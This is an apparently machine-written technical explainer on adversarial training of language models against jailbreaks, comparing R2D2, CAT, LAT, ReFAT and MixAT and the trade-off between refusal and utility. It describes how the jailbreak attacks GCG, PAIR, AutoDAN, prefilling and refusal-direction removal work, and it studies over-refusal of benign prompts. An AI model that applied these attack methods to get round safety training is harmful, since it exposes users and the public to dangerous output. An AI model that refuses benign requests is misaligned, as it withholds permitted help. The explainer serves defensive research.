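# Adversarial training against jailbreaks: balancing the refusal loss and the utility loss

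## Jailbreaks, refusal training and the two-part objective

A jailbreak is a harmful request altered so that a model trained to refuse the plain version answers it. Adversarial training fine-tunes a language model to refuse these altered requests too. An attack algorithm first alters each harmful training prompt to be as effective as it can against the model in its current state, and the training then makes the model more likely to refuse that version. The idea comes from image recognition.

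Adversarial training against jailbreaks can reward a model for refusing too much, because a model that refuses every prompt, including harmless ones, also refuses every jailbreak. Researchers therefore train on a two-part objective that combines a refusal loss with a utility loss, and a weight sets how much the refusal loss counts relative to the utility loss. Most published experiments on this balance use open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well their results apply to the far larger models behind commercial assistants.

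### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply $y$ is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. To teach refusal, developers collect pairs of a harmful prompt and a refusal and adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that product:

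$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is zero if the model assigns the refusal a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any token in the refusal approaches zero.

Refusal training takes surprisingly little data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned each of four base models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no instruction training, on 256 harmful prompts with safe replies and 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers. When the safe replies used the usual format, an apology followed by a reason, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of the plain harmful prompts in each of two test sets.

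The same model also complied with only about 40% of harmless prompts that look harmful. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and advised caution when handling balloons. Refusing a benign request is called over-refusal (Kim and Kim call it "false refusal"). It appeared here without any adversarial training, in a model trained on four benign examples for every harmful one. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) had already reported that some safety data makes replies less harmful with little loss of quality, while too much makes models refuse safe questions.

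### Why altered prompts get through

On four jailbreak-style benchmarks, the Llama model that had failed on 2% of plain harmful prompts failed on 21% on average. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, sort jailbreaks into token-level attacks, which insert or change individual tokens, and prompt-level attacks, in which a person or another model rewrites the whole request. Three automated attacks recur throughout the literature:

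- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens that an optimiser has selected to make a given harmful reply likely.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, guided by the target's answers.
- AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm.

They date from 2023 and are still used. The experiments in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) include all three, each optimised again for every defended model.

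In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a plain prompt can still answer an altered version of it, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the model to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt that appeals strongly to helpfulness ("for educational purposes") can outweigh the safety training. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model acquires its general abilities from vast amounts of text but learns to refuse from a small set of examples, so it can understand many prompts that resemble nothing in its refusal training. This explanation is plausible, but it labels the failures more than it describes a mechanism, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis.

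In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of their 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. A refusing opening is therefore nearly sufficient by itself, and fine-tuning can achieve most of its objective by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens. When they compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers, most of the difference was in those first tokens.

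It is easy to see from the product formula why this is fragile. Split the probability of a harmful reply $y$ after its first token:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p_\theta(y_{>1} \mid x, y_1)$$

Training can drive the first factor to almost zero and leave the second close to one. The product is then tiny, so the model refuses the plain prompt, but anything that gets the model past $y_1$ makes the rest of the harmful reply likely. Qi and colleagues forced the first few tokens of a harmful answer onto the Llama 2 chat model and let it continue. With 5 forced tokens, 42.1% of the continuations were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. GCG exploits the same weakness through the prompt, since it usually targets an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". Llama 2 is now an old model, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow in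 this sense, though it cites the 2024 work as support.

Qi and colleagues tried to repair this with better fixed examples. They trained on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after some tokens and turns into a refusal, mixed with benign data to preserve ordinary behaviour. This small intervention cut GCG's success rate on one test set from 65.6% to 19.0%, but the attack still worked on nearly one request in five. The examples stay the same throughout training, while an attacker can optimise against the finished model.

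### From images to harmful replies

Adversarial training closes that gap by putting the attacker inside the training loop. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

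In this formula $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the classification loss, and $\delta$ a change to the pixels from a set $S$ of permitted changes, usually ones too small for a person to notice. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues carried out the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient of the loss. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

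The formulation is attractive because of what a low value would prove. If the loss is small at the worst permitted change, it is small at every permitted change, so no attack from $S$ can succeed. (In practice the inner search finds a bad change and not provably the worst one.)

Adversarial training for language models differs from the image-classifier version more than the shared name suggests. An attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, but an attack on a chat model needs a particular kind of wrong output. The training attack therefore picks a specific harmful reply and searches for the change to the prompt that makes it most likely. In the image formula, the attack raises the loss on the correct label and training lowers it. In the language version, the attack raises the probability of the harmful reply, while training lowers that probability and also raises the probability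 of a safe reply, which the attack does not directly target. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) considers an attack that lowers the probability of the safe reply instead, but leaves it for future work. A low loss is therefore evidence about the harmful replies in the training set, in roughly their original wording, and guarantees nothing about a differently worded answer to the same request.

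The permitted changes differ too, because a jailbreak need not resemble the original prompt. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) stress in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that any input is allowed, so adversarial training here restricts what a model can output more than it smooths its response to small changes. R2D2, the training method they introduced alongside the benchmark, therefore trains against GCG suffixes made of real tokens. CAT, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, returns to small bounded changes, made to the vectors that represent the tokens, because these take far less computation.

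### The objective

With an attack of the second kind, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \cdot \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)\in D_h}\big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(\theta;\, x+\delta^*,\, \tilde y,\, y)\big]}_{\text{refusal loss}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_u}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]}_{\text{utility loss}}$$

$$\text{where} \quad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

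The notation follows Fu and Wang closely, except that $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ here stands for any refusal loss. The symbols are:

- $D_h$, the harmful dataset. Each entry has a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful reply $y$ that the attack aims at, and a safe reply $\tilde y$.
- $D_u$, the benign dataset, with ordinary prompts $x'$ and good answers $y'$.
- $x+\delta$, the prompt after the attack. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, and the attack adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of token $i$. For an attack on real tokens, read $x+\delta$ as the prompt with a suffix attached.
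- $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, the largest permitted length of each $\delta_i$.
- $\delta^*$, the most damaging change within that radius.
- $\alpha$, the balancing weight, a positive number that multiplies the refusal loss when the utility loss has weight 1.

In its simplest form, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the cross-entropy of the safe reply under attack, $-\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta^*)$. R2D2 and CAT add to this "toward" term an "away" term that lowers the probability of the harmful reply. Values of $\alpha$ are not always directly comparable between papers. Qi and colleagues multiply their two parts by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so their 0.2 corresponds to 0.25 here, and R2D2 adds its losses without weights, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$.

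A simplified training step might use one harmful prompt, "How do I blow up a house?", and one benign prompt, "How do I blow up a balloon?". The harmful prompt is paired with a reply that begins by agreeing to explain, and with the safe reply "Sorry, I can't do that", which CAT uses for every harmful prompt. The attack runs first, with the model's weights held fixed. It repeatedly adjusts the embeddings of the harmful prompt to make the agreeing reply more likely, and CAT uses ten iterations. The refusal loss then measures how improbable the safe reply is given the perturbed prompt, while the utility loss measures how improbable the good answer is given the unperturbed benign prompt. The optimiser multiplies the refusal loss by $\alpha$, adds the utility loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the sum. After this update the old perturbation is no longer the worst one, so CAT computes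 a new attack for the next batch.

To illustrate the role of $\alpha$ with invented numbers, suppose the safe reply has probability 0.02 under attack and the balloon answer has probability 0.3 (real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities). With only the toward term, the refusal loss is 3.91 and the utility loss is 1.20, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the total is 3.16. A change in the weights that raises the log-probability of the refusal by 1 lowers the total by 0.5, so it is still an improvement if the log-probability of the balloon answer falls by less than 0.5. In general, $\alpha$ sets how much log-probability the optimiser may give up on the benign answer for each unit it gains on the refusal.

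### Why the refusal loss cannot stand alone

Without the utility loss, a model could achieve a perfect refusal loss and still be useless. Every harmful prompt in CAT's training data has the same correct reply, so a model that always outputs "Sorry, I can't do that" gets a toward term of exactly zero. This holds under every possible perturbation, because the model ignores its input and perturbing it can't change the output. Image classifiers do not have this problem, since their training images carry different labels and a constant answer is wrong most of the time. Refusal data contain no examples where refusing is the wrong answer, so those examples have to come from other data.

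R2D2 includes a standard fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Mazeika and colleagues, who developed R2D2, say only that this loss is meant to preserve the model's utility. Xhonneux and colleagues go further, writing that the R2D2 team found it necessary to stop the model from refusing all prompts.

Adding the utility loss only partly prevents this collapse, because the model can still refuse harmless requests of kinds that the benign data don't cover. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with the R2D2 model, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also answered a request for bomb-making instructions if the request was polite. The harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and the model had evidently learned to treat that grammar as a sign of harm.

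### Attack success, over-refusal and the frontier

Judging the balance requires measuring both robustness and helpfulness. The attack success rate (ASR) measures robustness as the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. To compute it, Mazeika and colleagues have the model answer $N$ attacked prompts and use a classifier to mark each answer 1 if it carries out the harmful behaviour and 0 if not; the ASR is the average mark. One measure of helpfulness is the over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. Some authors instead report its complement, the compliance rate. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports compliance on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and on 1,000 everyday instructions.

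*TERM* (2026) plots each model's defence success on the vertical axis and its over-refusal on the horizontal axis, so better models sit towards the upper left. If one model beats another on one axis and at least equals it on the other, there is no reason to prefer the second. Removing every model beaten in this way leaves the Pareto frontier, along which gaining robustness means losing helpfulness, and vice versa. The choice between models on the frontier depends on taste or on what the model is for, whereas moving the frontier itself is progress. A low ASR alone does not show whether a method has moved the frontier or only moved along it. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that two strong earlier defences, one of them a form of adversarial training, suppressed jailbreaks but sharply increased over-refusal, though this result comes from a comparison with the paper's own method.

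Kim and Kim's results for Llama-3.1-8B are a small example, although they come from plain harmful prompts, not jailbreaks. The variants differ only in the wording of the safe replies used in training.

| Safe replies in training | Complies with harmful prompts, AdvBench | Complies with harmful prompts, MaliciousInstruct | Complies with harmless look-alikes, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% |
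| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Reason in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% |
| Reason naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% |

On AdvBench and XSTest, "reason only" and "reason naming the requested act" are on the frontier. The usual format, an apology and a reason, is not, because dropping the apology raises compliance on harmless prompts by 32 points with no loss on AdvBench. If MaliciousInstruct replaces AdvBench, "reason in general terms" joins the frontier and "reason only" drops off it. The formats differ by only a few in a hundred harmful prompts, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

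## How attacks are generated during training

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the kinds of attack that the inner maximisation can find. An attack may change the prompt's tokens, the embeddings of those tokens, or the latent activations, which are the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. The choice among these also largely determines how much compute training needs, because each weight update requires new attacks.

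### Token suffixes

R2D2 trains against an attack called GCG. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to propose several hundred variants of the current suffix, each with one token replaced, then runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. Mazeika and colleagues report that a full attack takes 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat at every training update.

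R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves their adversarial suffixes throughout training. At each update, it draws 8 prompts from the pool, runs 5 GCG steps on each against the current model, and computes the refusal loss on the results. The improved suffixes stay in the pool. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes diverse. Over the 500 updates of the published run, each slot in the pool is drawn about 22 times and receives about 110 GCG steps in total. An attacker typically runs 500 GCG steps against the finished model, which does not change during the attack.

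All the attacks in R2D2's pool are GCG attacks. R2D2 helped least against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robust training may need to include several different attacks.

### Gradient steps on embeddings

Attacks on embeddings are much faster because a vector can move slightly in any direction, while a token can only be swapped for another token. GCG has to treat the gradient as a hint and test candidates, whereas CAT can follow it directly. For each harmful prompt, Xhonneux and colleagues repeat this update ten times:

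$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the harmful reply and $\eta$ is the step size. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every coordinate moves by $\eta$ in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then shortens any $\delta_i$ longer than the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. Each repetition takes one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ lets each vector move by up to a twentieth of that length.

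The same paper introduces CAPO, which uses this attack but keeps the model close to its original version instead of training on benign data. Xhonneux and colleagues used CAPO to test whether the attack is necessary or fine-tuning on refusals is enough. Training without the attack lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma-2B and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini. Training with the attack lowered it by 52.5 and 25 points, respectively. The rates come from 40 prompts, so 2.5 points is a single prompt, but the difference between training with and without the attack is too large to be noise.

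The search does not need to be thorough, however. Training with one step as long as the radius, instead of ten small steps, cut GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by 62.5 points. GCG succeeded on four fewer prompts than after ten-step training, which is too small a difference to call an improvement, and scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests dropped slightly more.

### What the cheaper attack saves

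Xhonneux and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes in a whole training run: 165,632,000 for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. CAPO needs more than CAT because it attacks all 64 examples in each batch, all of them harmful, while CAT attacks only 8 and fills the rest of the batch with benign data. The paper's often-quoted factor of 299 is the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's. The ratio of R2D2's total to CAT's is 708.

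Neither factor is a good guide to how much compute the training takes in practice. *MIXAT* (2025), which compares several training methods, reports that CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter model. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 for 16 hours on eight A100s. The last row of the table gives both figures, and the other rows come from Xhonneux and colleagues.

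| Measure | R2D2 | CAT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attacked prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 129 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 708 |
| Seconds per weight update on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 490 |
| A100 hours for the whole training | 128 | 13 | 10 |

Part of the gap comes from the training settings assumed in the count. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, citing its code repository for the batch size. At the speed they measured, this run would take about 870 hours on one A100, nearly seven times as long as Mazeika and colleagues report. The R2D2 paper describes 500 updates with 8 attacked prompts each. With those numbers, the same formula gives about 10 million passes, or 45 times CAT's total.

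CAT still clearly needs less compute by every measure, but the saving in processor time is probably closer to a factor of ten than to several hundred. The saving also depends heavily on the implementation. Fu and Wang, for example, updated fewer of the weights and ran CAT on 7-billion-parameter models in about 16 minutes each.

### Perturbing activations

Unlike CAT, which changes the model's input, latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's internal activations. As a transformer processes each token, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. LAT adds a perturbation to this vector partway through the layers, and the later layers compute from the altered vector.

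Early versions of LAT used an untargeted attack, which made the desired reply less likely without aiming at any particular harmful one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the length of the perturbation at each layer. It uses the refusal loss with the harmful and safe replies swapped, so it makes the harmful reply more likely and the safe one less likely. CAT's attack only makes the harmful reply more likely. Targeted LAT perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attack and the training use different replies.

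Sheshadri and colleagues argue that activations represent concepts at a higher level of abstraction than embeddings do, so an attack on them should reach the source of the harmful behaviour more directly. They write that their results support this idea but don't confirm it. In their experiments with Llama 2, training against both the latent attack and an embedding attack like CAT's produced the most robust model on average. The untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

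The extra perturbations add almost no computation, since a single backward pass gives the gradients at every layer. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that training with the embedding attack takes 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training, and that adding the latent attack leaves this figure unchanged. For R2D2, the figure was 6,558 times. R2D2 therefore takes over 700 times as many passes as their method, but they measured only about a 36-fold difference in processor hours. The pass count ignores parallel processing, which helps GCG because a processor can evaluate many candidate suffixes at once.

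LAT is harder to set up than CAT. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the four layers by trial and error, searched for a suitable perturbation size in every experiment, and found that both choices affected the results. *MIXAT* reports that retraining with their public code did not reproduce the robustness of their released Llama 3 model. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke one of their own Llama 3 models by hand with a question about the history of Molotov cocktails, framed as schoolwork, that went on to ask how to make one.

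### Simulating a jailbroken model

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes its perturbation directly instead of searching for it as LAT does. It builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. If the attacker moves the activations of a harmful prompt along that direction towards those of harmless prompts, the model tends to comply.

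Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, write the ReFAT perturbation as a difference of two averages:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{benign}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}[h(x)], \qquad h'(x) = h(x) + \lambda \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. If the average harmful activation were $(3, 1)$ and the average benign one $(1, 1)$, then $v$ would be $(-2, 0)$. Adding $v$ moves a harmful prompt along the first coordinate, where the two groups differ, and leaves the second unchanged. Training then teaches the model to refuse from this altered state. Computing $v$ takes only forward passes and needs no harmful reply as a target. A related method, Deep-Refusal, removes refusal directions at random layers and token positions, which trains the model to refuse from many partly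 jailbroken states.

All these methods assume that different jailbreaks leave the model in similar internal states. If they do, training on those states covers many prompts at once, including ones nobody has written yet. Chen and colleagues object that real jailbreaks produce more varied behaviour than this assumption suggests. A jailbroken model may comply directly, play a role, write code or answer in another language. They argue that removing one refusal direction mostly produces direct compliance, and that targeted LAT repeats a narrow set of harmful replies.

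Their own method searches for several perturbations at once, without any target reply. It learns $K$ unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, adding each in turn to the activations at an early layer. For each $v_k$, it computes $c_k$, the resulting shift in the activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. It chooses the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$.

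The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For two shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm of $C$ is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. Each $c_k$ is an average, so opposite movements cancel, and it can only be large if the vector moves most prompts in a similar direction.

This objective has no term for harm. It relies on an aligned model refusing harmful prompts by default, so a large and consistent shift away from the model's usual state is likely to end the refusal. A large shift could also produce nonsense, and varied nonsense would satisfy the objective just as well. Chen and colleagues therefore check the outputs by having the model answer each prompt under every vector, grouping the answers by meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same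 thing, and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ if there are eight answers with eight different meanings.

On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they report that the attack stayed effective and produced significantly more varied harmful answers than earlier attacks. They also report better robustness to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. The argument for variety is convincing, but the result is new and comes from the group that designed the method, and other groups have had trouble reproducing latent training before.

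### Starting from rephrased prompts

The attacks on embeddings and activations described so far start from a bluntly worded harmful request and search its neighbourhood. A persuasive rewrite of the same request may lie far outside that neighbourhood. The method in *MIXAT*, called MixAT, moves the starting point. It first rewrites the prompt using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then runs CAT's gradient steps on the embeddings of the rewritten version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewrites of prompt $x$, the permitted inputs are

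$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

By default, half the batches use rewritten prompts and half use the originals. *MIXAT* calls this mixing ratio α, but it is unrelated to the balancing weight. The models were weaker against persuasive prompts when too few batches used rewrites. With too many, they could become weaker against plain harmful requests, which were then rare in the training data. The ratio had no significant effect on helpfulness.

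*MIXAT* compares its combined attacks with a variant that trains on rewrites and on perturbed embeddings separately. On Llama-3-8B, at least one of several attacks succeeded for 37.5% of harmful requests after training with separate attacks, and for 25% after training with combined ones. The test covers only 40 requests, so the difference is five requests, but *MIXAT* also found the combination generally better across mixing ratios.

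A second comparison supports the basic idea of adversarial training. In a static version of MixAT, all the attacks come from the original model and stay fixed while the weights change. Compared with standard MixAT, this raised the share of requests with at least one successful attack from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B, and from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B. Together with the one-step result for CAPO, this suggests that training attacks can be quite crude as long as they target the current model.

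Rewriting costs less than a dollar per training run. *MIXAT* estimates the total cost for Zephyr-7B at about \$11, against \$20 for CAT and \$192 for R2D2. MixAT costs less than CAT only because it trains for 300 updates instead of 760, and each update takes longer than CAT's. The paper also applies the method to models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, larger than most in this literature, for about \$30 and \$53.

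MixAT's main remaining weakness is GCG. Token attacks are still useful in training, since adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training mix reduced this weakness. But this made training use about eight times as much compute, even though each attack ran for only 100 steps.

### Why training on embeddings helps against tokens

CAT's attack adds no tokens and moves the embeddings of existing ones to points that generally match nothing in the vocabulary, so it is not obvious that CAT should protect a model against GCG's suffixes.

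Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness to embedding attacks tracks robustness to token attacks. They trained versions of Gemma-2B with CAPO, attacked each version both ways, and compared the losses the attacks reached. A higher loss means that the harmful reply remained less likely. The two losses were strongly correlated ($r = 0.99$, $p = 0.0075$), and they concluded that robustness to embedding attacks can be a reliable proxy for robustness to token attacks.

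This evidence is weak. The paper does not state how many models the correlation covers, but for a sample of four the p-value equals $1 - |r|$, which matches the reported 0.0075 exactly. All of them are versions of one small model. Stronger training would raise both losses together even if the two attacks had little else in common. GCG also resembles the training attack in that both use gradients to make a chosen reply likely. Attacks that rewrite the prompt, such as PAIR, do not use gradients this way, and CAT left PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini unchanged at 40%.

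Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation, using a much simpler system than a chat model. Their model consists of an embedding matrix $W$ and one layer of attention without the usual nonlinearity. It receives a prompt of $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and must predict the answer for a new input $x_q$. Within a prompt, every $y_i$ is the same linear function of $x_i$, but the function changes between prompts, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Training perturbs the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. The attack at test time changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix.

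The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. With many examples and inputs of variance 1, their solution for the trained model reduces to

$$\hat y = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + \epsilon^2} \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i y_i\Big) \cdot x_q$$

where $w$ is the single entry of $W$. The term in brackets is the model's estimate of the hidden function, and the fraction in front shrinks it. With $w = 1$, the fraction is 1 without adversarial training and 0.5 at $\epsilon = 1$. If an attacker corrupts some examples, the same fraction shrinks the effect of the corruption. Training on perturbed embeddings makes the model rely less on its examples, and this protects it however the attacker changes them.

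The general result is an upper bound on the expected squared error under attack:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest, and $d$ is the embedding dimension. The first term falls as $\epsilon$ grows, which is how Fu and Wang explain why CAT works.

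The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the weights start from a special pattern, and training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. It also requires the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs, which is harmless for language models because they have far more vocabulary entries than embedding dimensions. More seriously, the bound does not strictly show that a larger radius always helps, because the singular values result from training and may themselves change with $\epsilon$.

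The constant term also matters, because the prediction in the one-dimensional formula goes to zero for every input as $\epsilon$ grows with $w$ fixed. Such a model ignores its examples, which makes it both immune to attack and useless. This is very close to a chat model that refuses everything, but the theorem covers only error under attack, not how much ordinary performance is lost at a given radius. The theorem also has no equivalent of a harmful reply or a refusal. It shows that robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs in a simple system, which makes CAT's success less mysterious but does not establish that real models work this way.

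Fu and Wang's experiments on real models keep $\epsilon$ at 0.05 throughout, so they do not settle the question. The experiments test a different implication of the bound, that very large or very small singular values hurt robustness, by adding a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's objective. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of helpfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness fell sharply and robustness changed little. Fu and Wang also lowered the balancing weight from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty, so the comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1 made surprisingly little difference, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients.

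### How the radius shifts the balance

The perturbation radius affects the balance between robustness and helpfulness even when the balancing weight stays the same. A larger radius allows larger perturbations, so the model has to refuse a wider range of inputs, some of which may resemble benign prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma-2B with CAPO, varying $\epsilon$ and one other setting. The results ranged from very robust models with no measurable usefulness to models slightly more useful and less robust than the original.

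The paper contradicts itself about the effect of raising $\epsilon$. In the main text, a larger $\epsilon$ increases robustness and reduces utility. In an appendix, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.0125 to 0.1 lowers the loss that GCG reaches from 14.9 to almost zero, which means less robustness, and raises the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0 to about 0.39.

The main text is more likely to be right, and the settings are probably in reverse order in the appendix. The original Gemma-2B scores 0.389 on MMLU, so the model at the end of the appendix's range with the least harm to MMLU looks almost unchanged by adversarial training, as expected with a very small radius. Similarly, in the experiment without any attack, which is equivalent to a radius of zero, MMLU stayed within 0.1 points of the original and robustness barely improved. In both accounts, robustness and utility moved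 in opposite directions.

The radius also limits the protection that training provides, since the trained models resisted embedding attacks better than the originals only when the attacks stayed within it. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the attack broke every CAT and CAPO model they tested.

Results at different radii are hard to compare because the best value varies between models and the reporting is inconsistent. For CAT on Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 in the main text of the paper but 0.3 in its table of settings. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it is 0.05 or 0.075 in both. Copying a balancing weight from one experiment to another can therefore produce a noticeably more cautious model, or a weaker one, if the radius also changes.

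## The refusal loss

The refusal loss determines what the model learns from an attacked prompt. In CAT it has two terms, one for the safe reply $\tilde y$ and one for the harmful reply $y$ that the attack has just made more likely:

$$\ell_{\text{ref}} = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward term}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away term}}$$

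R2D2 has the same toward term but a different away term, $-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)\big)$. Both away terms fall as the harmful reply becomes less likely.

The toward term trains only the tokens of the refusal. Making the refusal more likely leaves less probability for all other replies, but it has no direct effect on what the model writes after "Sure, here is", which is where a model with a fragile refusal fails. The away term is useful because it covers every token of the harmful reply, including those after that opening.

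### Two away terms

The difference between the two away terms is easiest to see with a harmful reply of one token. Let $z$ be the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability $p$. With the other logits fixed, the gradients are

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p, \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p$$

Training lowers $z$ in proportion to these values.

| Probability of the harmful token | Push from $\log p$ (CAT) | Push from $-\log(1-p)$ (R2D2) |
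|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

R2D2's version looks more sensible because it pushes the harmful token's probability down hard while the token is likely and stops once the token is very unlikely. CAT's version barely pushes at first, and it keeps pushing however unlikely the token becomes.

Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that R2D2's version gave a considerably worse trade-off in their setting. They could not find a model trained with it that was robust and still had some utility. They don't explain why, but the length of real replies may be part of the reason. If $p$ is the probability of the whole reply, the gradient of $-\log(1-p)$ is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. If a reply has 20 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.8, then $p$ is about 0.012. The model would write this reply quite readily,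 yet R2D2's term pushes against it only about 1% as strongly as CAT's.

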